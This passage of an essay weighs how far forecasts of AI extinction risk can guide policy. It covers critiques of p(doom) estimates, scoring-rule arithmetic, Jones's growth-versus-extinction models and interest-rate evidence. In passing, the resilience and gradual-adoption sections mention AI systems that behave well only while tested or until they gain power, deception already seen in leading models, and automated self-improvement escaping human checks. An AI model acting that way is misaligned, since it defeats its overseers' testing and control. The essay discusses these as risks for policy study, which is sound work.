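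That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which produces what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a 2022 tournament in which estimates still differed by a factor of a hundred after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. They were also unimpressed by the written reasons, which included speculation that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone.

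Critics also say that subjective estimates merely spare forecasters from explaining themselves. This is unfair to Carlsmith, who published a long argument for each of his six steps, but his reasons don't determine his figures. Someone who accepted his whole argument for step 3 could still give it 20% or 60% instead of 40%, which would change his original total from 5.1% to 2.6% or 7.7%. A government could therefore explain Carlsmith's concern to the public but would struggle to justify using 5.1% rather than half that.

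### What a track record can reveal

Forecasters who can't explain an estimate might still earn trust by being right about other things, which was Alexander's argument for Samotsvety's 17%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics but doubt that the skill carries over to AI. They wouldn't think an alien landing any more likely if someone with an excellent record on elections predicted one within a year without giving evidence.

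Long-range forecasts also take too long to check. Some researchers avoid the wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, which worked well in a study of COVID-19 policies. But when there is little evidence, the easiest way to predict other people's answers may be to start from the last published median.

Their most original argument is that a good forecasting record may not show that someone can estimate the probability of rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better record. She may have earned that record on everyday questions while overestimating the probability of rare dangers by a factor of 10,000.

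To show how hard it can be to detect overestimates of small probabilities from a forecaster's record, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the truth, and G does too, except that she never goes below 1%. They estimate that if F and G forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

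The numbers are so large because F's advantage is tiny. G's floor, ε, is 0.01. G is wrong only when the true probability p is below ε, which is true of a fraction ε of events. Under the Brier rule, forecasting ε when the true probability is p adds (ε − p)² to the expected penalty. This extra penalty averages ε²/3 over values of p from 0 to ε. Since it applies to only a fraction ε of events, F's overall advantage is ε³/3 per forecast. The logarithmic rule penalizes errors near zero more heavily, so G's average extra penalty on those events is about ε/4, and F's overall advantage is about ε²/4 per forecast.

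Luck affects scores far more than F's advantage does. Even a forecaster who knows every true probability will score well on some questions and badly on others, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1. The average of N scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). F's advantage shows only if it is larger than this standard deviation, so N must exceed 0.1 divided by the square of the advantage. An advantage of ε² therefore requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, and an advantage of ε³ requires on the order of 1/ε⁶. A stricter calculation, for a 95% chance that the advantage shows, gives about two billion and two trillion forecasts respectively.

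Most of the luck cancels out if F and G forecast the same events, as rivals in a tournament do, because they give identical answers on 99% of the questions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider this case, but we can roughly estimate the N it requires. Under the logarithmic rule, the difference between the two scores on a question has a variance of about ε²/4, far below 0.1. For a 95% chance of leading, F's average advantage has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so N must be about 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)², or 11/ε². For the Brier rule, the same reasoning gives 8/ε².

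| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per forecast | ε²/4 = 0.000025 | ε³/3 = 0.00000033 |
| Forecasts needed, different events | order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million | order of 1/ε⁶, or 1 trillion |
| Forecasts needed, same events | 11/ε², or about 110,000 | 8/ε², or about 80,000 |

That is still beyond any real record. Someone who answered ten questions a day would need about thirty years to reach 110,000.

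The example does make G's exaggeration harder to detect than necessary, because only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. Among 110,000 questions, about 1,100 have a true probability below 1%. G expects eleven of those events to happen, and only five or six do. A tournament that asked only about such events could therefore reveal her exaggeration with about 1,100 questions. A larger exaggeration would take fewer questions to detect. If she gave 1% to events whose true probability was one in a million, 300 independent questions would almost certainly pass without a single event. If her forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that.

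Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the systematic overestimation of rare events undetectable. But it would take about 30,000 questions to detect that a forecaster was assigning a probability of one in ten thousand to events whose true probability was one in a million. And a forecaster who passed such a test on floods and bank failures might still overestimate the danger from AI.

### Who has to prove what

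Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a high p(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment. Forecasting attracts many effective altruists, who tend to worry about extinction already. A few elections would expose forecasters who always favoured incumbents, but nothing similar corrects forecasts of extinction.

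They also blame the scoring rules. They think an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range because the logarithmic rule penalizes misplaced near-certainty so heavily. This is only partly right, since a forecaster who finds 0.1% and 1% equally plausible gets her best expected score by reporting the average, 0.55%, and would do worse with 1%. They concede in a footnote that reporting the mean gives the best expected score, but object that the median may be closer to what people intuitively call a true belief. The same disagreement arose over Bates's 1.6%.

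They deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low, such as Yudkowsky's complaint about splitting a risk into too many steps. They find such reasons less persuasive, but they mainly argue that the burden of proof falls on advocates of restriction, who rely on high estimates. A low estimate used to justify restricting people's freedom would deserve the same scrutiny.

This rule determines who has to make the case, but a failure to prove that the risk is high doesn't show that it is low.

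It is not obvious that the burden of proof belongs on those who want to restrict AI. Before a medicine can be sold, the drug company has to show that it is safe; the regulator doesn't have to show that it is deadly. A supporter of AI restrictions could argue that developers are imposing a risk on everyone else, and that reasonable people reject the belief that the risk is small. The principle of public justification doesn't settle who bears the burden, because a government that permits a dangerous activity also relies on a belief that some of its citizens reject. The comparison with medicines supports a duty to test AI systems better than it supports a ban on building them, since a drug company can at least run a trial to win approval.

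### Does unreliability favour leaving AI alone?

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in 2024 that probabilities are useful even for events without a clear reference class, because they make people accountable. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, others have a reason to discount that person's assurances. She thought the exact spread of p(doom)s mattered less to policymakers than finding out which events would be warning signs, and she wanted forecasts to complement written scenarios.

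She gave the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Commentators disagreed in the winter of 2021–22 about whether it would happen. The Metaculus forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast was informative, but like Samotsvety's 17%, it came from people with plenty of experience forecasting similar questions, and nobody has that experience for extinction.

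Another of her examples supports her more than she seems to have noticed. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at about one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers conflict, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's whole estimate. Nobody could have found that mistake if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

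Narayanan and Kapoor give their own example of how badly people can communicate with numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But people learned how differently Khan used the word "optimist" only because she gave a number.

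This view is stronger when the number adds nothing to the argument. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and told readers that Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. In the quoted remarks, Sanders appealed to the fact that leading scientists are concerned, which would have worked equally well without a percentage.

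Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Hickman about shorter-range forecasts. They want people to forecast AI's test results and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those. But they warn that the definitions can mislead. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but under the question's definition, success in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science counted as a match.

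Aryeh Englander's reply, posted under the 2024 essay, is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Englander asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts about AI are so unreliable. He was happy to prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought governments should also check that those policies help if the risk is high. He didn't claim that restriction was the right choice.

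Englander is right, because the claim that restrictions will increase the risk is itself a forecast of how companies, governments and rivals will behave for years to come, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer no track record for such forecasts either. Cowen had a similar problem when he combined agnosticism with confidence that America should go ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid this problem by relying on their rule about the burden of proof, which requires them to show only that nobody has justified the restrictions. But then they have to give up the stronger claim that restrictions do harm.

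Another commenter on the essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a law would change the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't show. People can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to prevent it, but AI has no such baseline because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Alexander ran into this problem when he had to decide whether his 20% should allow for a pause agreed by the United States and China. The commenter concluded that probabilities were useless here, which goes too far, because a forecaster can give one estimate with a particular law and another without it. But she would have to justify both, and the difference may be small.

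### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. A normal technology, in their sense, can still be very important. Narayanan compared AI's importance to that of electricity in a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He called existential threats a valid worry, but expected AI's effects to take decades because so much has to happen between a new capability and its use.

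Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay classes catastrophe from AI with unintended goals as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could help determine whether it is. Early that year, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor don't call nuclear war speculative, because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty about it. The label doesn't indicate how large a risk is, though, and astronomers had good reason to keep watching an asteroid with a 2% chance of impact.

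"AI as Normal Technology" expects dangerous systems to fail before anyone trusts them with important tasks. For example, if a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, its owners would shut it down. But a system that behaves well only during tests could still be trusted with such tasks. The paper accepts that leading models have already shown some deception. It treats this as an engineering problem and expects AI to help detect it. That expectation may prove right, but it is also a forecast.

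In their view, cost-benefit analysis can't make the usual estimates a sound basis for policy, because nobody knows whether a given restriction would raise or lower the danger, or how to value lost freedom. They don't expect compromise to work either. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and make everyone depend on the same few safeguards. Spreading AI widely would have the opposite effects. They therefore want policies that people with different values can accept, and that at least do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

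Most of their proposals come under what they call resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and keep working. They would fund research on AI's risks, bring more technical expertise into government, build early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and require developers to report accidents. They expect these measures to help no matter what AI turns out to be.

They oppose "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open models. They argue that too many organisations already know how to build capable systems, that falling costs would force governments to police the limits ever more harshly, and that a single leak could defeat the limits.

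One group of their proposals conflicts with their advice that governments proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. They recommend encouraging competition and the release of open models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government that changed course couldn't recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Their safer proposals also require some judgement of probability. A government with a fixed budget has to divide it between, say, defending hospitals against hackers and learning to control superhuman AI, and the sensible split depends on how likely each danger is.

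### Where Narayanan and Kapoor have moved

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

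They explained there that an intervention is extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They recalled that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

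They also conceded more than they had before, accepting that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. They estimated that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help for a few months, if defenders used that time to prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they don't think the American federal government is good at any of these. A president can restrict a few companies much more easily than build resilience. This difficulty weakens their case in practice, because if governments don't build resilience, restricting AI has to be compared with doing very little. They would rather repair the normal process of government, but they give no reason to think this will happen before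 the dangerous capabilities spread.

In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the whole framework holds unless and until something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He later argued, in a note about a chart on the automation of Anthropic's research, that people can stay in control if they keep enough points at which to check the work, but that this could fail if self-improvement is fully automated. He didn't think the chart implied that an intelligence explosion was close, but he called fully automated self-improvement a much more important and practical target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power or harm.

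In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor told governments to reject policies that restrict AI development, which would include limits on closed-loop self-improvement. A government could define and limit this activity without estimating how likely a disaster is. But a company that considered the activity harmless could ask for the justification that Narayanan and Kapoor demand of others. The government couldn't base that justification on past frequencies or a tested theory, so it would have to rely on someone's judgement that the danger is serious enough.

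## How economists model the risk, and what markets imply

Economists can avoid some of the argument over how likely an AI disaster is by asking how large a risk AI's benefits would justify. A government would then only have to judge whether the real risk was above or below that limit, which is easier than defending an exact figure. Stanford economist Charles Jones has calculated limits ranging from about 1% to more than 90%, depending mainly on how much people gain from being richer and whether AI would also help them live longer.

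### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models an AI that raises growth in consumption to 10% a year but has some chance each year of killing everyone. Weighing the growth against the risk requires a value for a year of life. Economists commonly value the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million. Over 40 remaining years, that comes to $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what the average American consumes annually.

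In Jones's example, running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the extra growth exceeds six times the chance of extinction. If the chance is 1% a year, the expected loss is worth 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. If it is 2%, the loss is worth 12%, and society should never switch the AI on. Jones admits he made up both risk figures, and the decision depends on a difference of one percentage point that nobody knows how to measure.

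Even if the risk of extinction is 1% a year, society should eventually stop running the AI, because richer people have more to lose from extinction and less to gain from further growth. How soon depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If someone's consumption rises tenfold, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to them when γ is 1, a hundredth when γ is 2, and a thousandth when γ is 3. With γ at 1, Jones finds it best to run the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and there is a one in three chance that everyone dies along the way. With γ at 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

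A simpler illustration, in the spirit of Jones's model but not taken from it, makes the role of γ easier to see. Suppose AI would immediately and permanently multiply everyone's consumption by fifty, and society has to decide once whether to accept a chance δ of extinction in return. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, the value of a year of life is

u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1, and u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ is above 1.

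The constant ū makes a year of life today worth 6, and death is worth 0. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − δ) × u(50) is more than 6, so the largest acceptable risk δ is 1 − 6/u(50).

| γ | Value of a year today | With fifty times the consumption | With unlimited consumption | Largest acceptable risk for the fifty-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9.91 | no limit | 39.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.98 | 7 | 14.0% |
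| 3 | 6 | 6.4998 | 6.5 | 7.7% |

When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, however rich people already are, but when γ is 2, it halves the remaining distance to a ceiling of 7. Life today is worth 6, so in that case no amount of wealth could justify more than a one in seven chance of losing it.

Jones's second model also treats extinction as a one-off risk, but his limits are lower because he compares AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year rather than with no growth. When γ is 2, that growth raises the average discounted value of a future year to 6.5 even without AI. Unlimited consumption would raise it only to 7, which justifies a risk of at most 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1%. The table gives his limits with and without longer lives.

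| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in exchange for unlimited consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, and higher values are common in economics. If γ is 2 and AI only makes people richer, Ord's one-in-ten risk is too high on any of these assumptions, but Bates's 1.6% is acceptable. So economists who accept Jones's model can still disagree about whether to build AI if their estimates of p(doom) differ.

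People may also disagree about how much risk to accept because some are poorer than others. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times her annual consumption, while the average American values it at six times theirs. For growth of 10% a year, she would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, and the average American would accept up to 1.7%. But running the AI would expose them both to the same risk.

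### If AI also lengthens lives

In the last two columns of the table, AI halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. For γ = 2 and 10% growth, the limit on acceptable extinction risk rises from 4.9% to 29.0%, enough to make Alexander's 20% acceptable. The limit rises because extra consumption adds less to people's lives as they get richer, while a healthy year at 150 may be worth as much as one at 50. Longer lives can also be compared directly with the loss from extinction, since both can be measured in years of life. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, a society that counted all years of life equally would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

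Giving more weight to distant generations lowers the limit on acceptable risk if AI only brings wealth, but raises it if AI also lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case when Jones discounts the future less. In the second case, it rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would enjoy the extra years.

The 91.2% figure depends heavily on the assumption that, without AI, people would keep dying at today's rate forever. If ordinary medicine would eventually halve the death rate anyway, AI would only bring that gain forward, and risking every later generation for it would make much less sense. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, which extends the model, similarly finds that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks.

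Jones's model also offers only two choices, using AI now or never using it, though he concedes that it may be best to wait while the danger can still be reduced. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. If AI would cut the death rate by half a percentage point, each year of delay means that about 0.5% of the population die who would otherwise have lived. Over five years, that is about 2.5%. Leaving aside lost consumption, a five-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points, for example from 10% to 7%. The extension adds an option to pause, and with its corrected code, a pause is best under some assumptions. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse than the equivalent number of separate deaths, and they would have reason to wait longer.

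### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. He begins with COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's GDP as they stayed home and businesses closed. He then values a life at $10 million, as American agencies do when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per head of about $85,000.

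How much society should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal amount is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, or roughly $4.6 trillion a year for the United States, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result excludes the welfare of future generations, and including even one generation the size of today's population raises the optimal share to 29.5% of GDP.

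Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't rely on the value of the far future, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Their cost-benefit argument partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for public justification, since governments already use the same value of life for roads and air pollution. But governments can estimate how dangerous a road is from accident records, and they have no such records for AI.

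Jones runs 10 million simulations to account for this uncertainty, drawing the extinction risk from between 0% and 2% and varying his other main assumptions just as widely. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the rest it is almost always zero, because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. By his rule of thumb, with the other assumptions from his main case, spending nothing is best once the risk falls below about a third of one percent. Raising the risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% therefore changes the best level of spending from nothing to trillions of dollars.

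The 8.1% average also depends on treating every value in each range as equally likely. Alexander's 50% rule had a similar weakness, since a different range would give a different average. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the risk. Jones's results make a good case for spending enough to find out, but a weaker one for spending 8% of GDP immediately. Even 1% of American GDP would be close to $300 billion a year. For comparison, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the 2025 capital spending of the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion.

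### Gradual adoption and small gains

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how fast society should adopt a technology that might turn out to cause a disaster short of extinction. According to *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), they found that if society can't reverse the adoption, it should adopt the technology gradually and "wait and see".

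An invented example shows why adopting a technology in stages can be worth more than adopting it everywhere at once. Suppose a new technology would bring each of a hundred industries $10 billion if it is safe, including $1 billion in the first year. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case each industry that has adopted it loses $60 billion and can't go back. If every industry adopts it at once, the expected gain is $3 billion each, or $300 billion in total. If ten industries try it first, and after a year everyone knows whether it is safe, the expected gain for those ten is still $30 billion in total. The other ninety adopt it only if it is safe. They miss the first year's benefits, so each has a 90% chance of gaining $9 billion and no chance of a loss. That adds $729 billion, which brings the total expected gain to $759 billion, more than double the gain from adopting it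 all at once.

If industries could cheaply abandon a harmful technology, they would have much less reason to wait before adopting it. Waiting also helps only if the trial reveals the danger. A trial could probably show that an AI system gives bad medical advice or lets hackers into a bank. It would be less informative about a system that behaves well until it has enough power, which is the possibility that worried Carlsmith. Evidence about extinction risk has to come from tests, research and smaller accidents.

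Acemoglu has separately forecast that AI will do little for the economy, and people sometimes find this reassuring about its dangers too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that he expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, where productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. After ten years, output would be about 0.7% higher than without AI. He reasons that most tasks AI can currently affect are either of low value or ones it can't yet do reliably.

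Acemoglu's forecast concerns AI that companies might realistically adopt in the near term, not systems that surpass people at nearly everything. Even if near-term AI can't profitably do most office work, that seems to be only weak evidence that more capable systems won't take over the world. The forecast is also a poor reason for taking risks, because the less people expect to gain from AI, the less they lose by being careful with it. In Jones's first model, growth of 10% a year justifies a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7%, while an extra 0.07 points of growth justifies only about 0.012%, or roughly one in 8,600.

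### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists between October 2025 and February 2026 about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most intellectual and physical tasks, and research that used to take years takes months or days. On average, the economists gave moderate progress a 47.4% probability and rapid progress 14.0%.

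The economists expected the rapid scenario to raise growth by surprisingly little. Their median forecast without assuming any scenario was 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Assuming the rapid scenario, it was 3.3% for 2025–29 and 3.5% for 2045–49. That would still be a large gain over time, because an economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in twenty years, while one growing at 2.5% expands by 64%. The economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, around 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists were cautious about growth partly because of slow adoption, ageing populations and possible infrastructure shortages. AI experts, a group of company staff and policy researchers, had a median forecast of 5.3% growth for the late 2040s in the rapid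 scenario.

The final panel had 69 economists. Karger and colleagues looked for people who had published on the economics of AI or on growth and technology, speakers at conferences on AI and the economy, and staff at the hundred leading economics institutions. They also invited Nobel laureates and other prominent economists, but only two of them took part. Participants earned $100 an hour for a survey that took about eight hours. Of the 4,866 economists and AI experts invited, 147 finished it, or about 3%. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted their answers by experience and region, which changed the results little. They couldn't correct for everything else that might make someone willing to take part.

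The economists who forecast 3.5% growth answered questions about growth, jobs, inequality and policy, not about catastrophe, so their forecast is not a prediction that nothing terrible will happen. A median is also barely affected by unlikely disasters. Suppose an economist thinks growth will be around 3.5% if humanity survives, with a 10% chance that it is below 1%, but also sees a 5% chance that AI kills everyone. If she counts extinction as the worst possible growth, her median falls only to about 3.4%. She might equally leave extinction out, because there would be no GDP to forecast.

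The wider range of the economists' answers sets, at best, a loose upper limit on the chance they gave to extinction. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave a 10% chance that growth would be below 1% in the late 2040s. If economists counted extinction as a collapse in GDP, the typical one gave it at most a 10% chance, a limit as high as Ord's estimate.

The survey gives some support to people who fear AI. Their case starts from systems that outdo humans at most work, and the economists gave those a 14% chance of existing by 2030. The economists' growth forecasts were low mainly because they doubted that such systems would change the economy much. The obstacles they cite, such as building permits and cautious managers, might hold back growth for decades but wouldn't necessarily stop someone from using AI to design a virus.

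### Doom, abundance and interest rates

Cowen complained that market prices showed no sign of doom, and told people who expect it to bet on falling prices. Chow and colleagues think share prices are a poor indicator of whether investors expect doom. Fear of extinction should lower share prices. Faster growth could raise profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. They propose looking at long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates instead.

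People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract savings. In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate equals people's impatience, plus γ times the growth they expect, plus the yearly chance of extinction. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1, expected growth is 2% and there is no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. Adding a 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 5%. If people instead expected growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their threshold for transformative AI that goes well, the rate would be 31%.

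Chow and colleagues found that higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, although they had few independent periods to compare. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave a similar result. In their original post from early 2023, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates for loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

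The test is better at ruling out high estimates of extinction risk than low ones. If investors saw a 90% chance of extinction within thirty years, the yield on a thirty-year bond should be about 7.7 percentage points higher than otherwise. The difference is 2.3 points for a 50% chance and only about 0.35 points for Ord's 10%, which ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide. Low rates are therefore evidence against the claim that investors share Yudkowsky's view, but only weak evidence on whether they see a 10% risk or none.

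Many people who worry about AI also expect great wealth if it goes well, which makes the test more demanding. A bond payment is worthless to someone who is dead, and nearly worthless to someone who already has everything she wants. If investors gave extinction a 10% chance and such abundance a 40% chance, the payment would be worthless or nearly so in half of all futures, and the yield should rise by the full 2.3 points. Because both expectations raise rates, we couldn't tell from a sharp rise in rates whether investors had become more hopeful or more afraid.

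Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that faster growth need not raise rates because economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI's main benefits are treatments and products that nobody can buy yet, for instance, people may save for them instead of borrowing to buy more of what is already on sale. Greater uncertainty can also make people save more as a precaution. And if AI lengthens lives as much as Jones imagines, people will have many more years of retirement to save for.

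Models by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, give opposite predictions of how AI would affect interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that when AI takes over human work, its earnings will go to people in proportion to the wealth they already hold. People would then compete to build up wealth beforehand, which could push one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. In a later paper, quoted in a Blockworks newsletter, Maresca finds that the safe interest rate could fall to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Because the predicted rate depends so much on the model's assumptions, a low interest rate is weak evidence against AI-driven growth.

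It is also hard to profit from a correct forecast of extinction. A trader who expects interest rates to rise can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back later at a lower price. If the real yield on a thirty-year bond that pays everything at the end rises from 2% to 4%, its price falls by 44%. But she gains only if other investors come to share her fears while there is still time to spend the money. If they stay calm for ten years, her clients will probably have left long before she is proved right, so even traders who expect extinction have reason to concentrate on the next few months.

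Chow and colleagues' theory doesn't require anyone to make such a trade. Rates would rise if enough ordinary people saved less because they expected AI to make them rich or kill them, and research links people's saving to their risk of dying. However, people will only change their plans if they take these possibilities seriously, and even someone who thinks catastrophe is likely still needs money in case she is wrong. If most investors trust current prices, as Keynes thought, those prices may contain very little information about AI.

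### What bonds did when new models came out

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so economists have also looked at how rates change when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, first studied US government bonds around the releases of AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if investors had learned that abundance or extinction was closer. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" to the question in the paper's title.

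Andrews and Farboodi themselves draw a different conclusion. They think investors do take transformative AI seriously, since its progress seems to affect the price of bonds that have nothing directly to do with AI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates up to December 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Average yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around these dates. To separate good news about AI progress from bad, they checked whether Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer or further away around each release. Yields fell mainly around the 17 dates when it moved closer.

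The statistical evidence is moderately strong. Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with thousands of random sets of dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found about a 4% chance that luck alone would produce a movement as large as the one in the 15 trading days on either side of a release. With 30 days on either side, the chance was 13%. A second test, which allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another, gave 8% for the shorter window and 15% for the longer one.

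The meaning of the fall in yields is much less clear. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Both are hard to believe as lasting effects. If the effects of all 30 releases added up, they would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 3 points. A 3-point fall is possible only if investors initially put that chance at 3% a year or more, and 3% a year comes to about 60% over thirty years.

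Another explanation is that good news about AI makes government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a 2026 essay written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, uses official rules of thumb for the federal budget. By these rules, if productivity growth is 0.1 points a year slower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending such as pensions. Faster growth would therefore leave much more money to repay bondholders. By the essay's estimate, an extra 0.1 points of growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully allowed for it. Yields fell by 0.09 points in the fifteen days around releases, which would correspond to about 0.01 points of extra growth. The same fall in yields would imply slightly lower expected growth in the previous model.

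AI could also lower yields by making people who already save a lot richer, so that they buy more bonds. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) separates open models from closed ones, which companies keep to themselves. As Andrews and Farboodi report, yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. Investors might expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to be more dangerous, and the simplest theory predicts higher yields either way.

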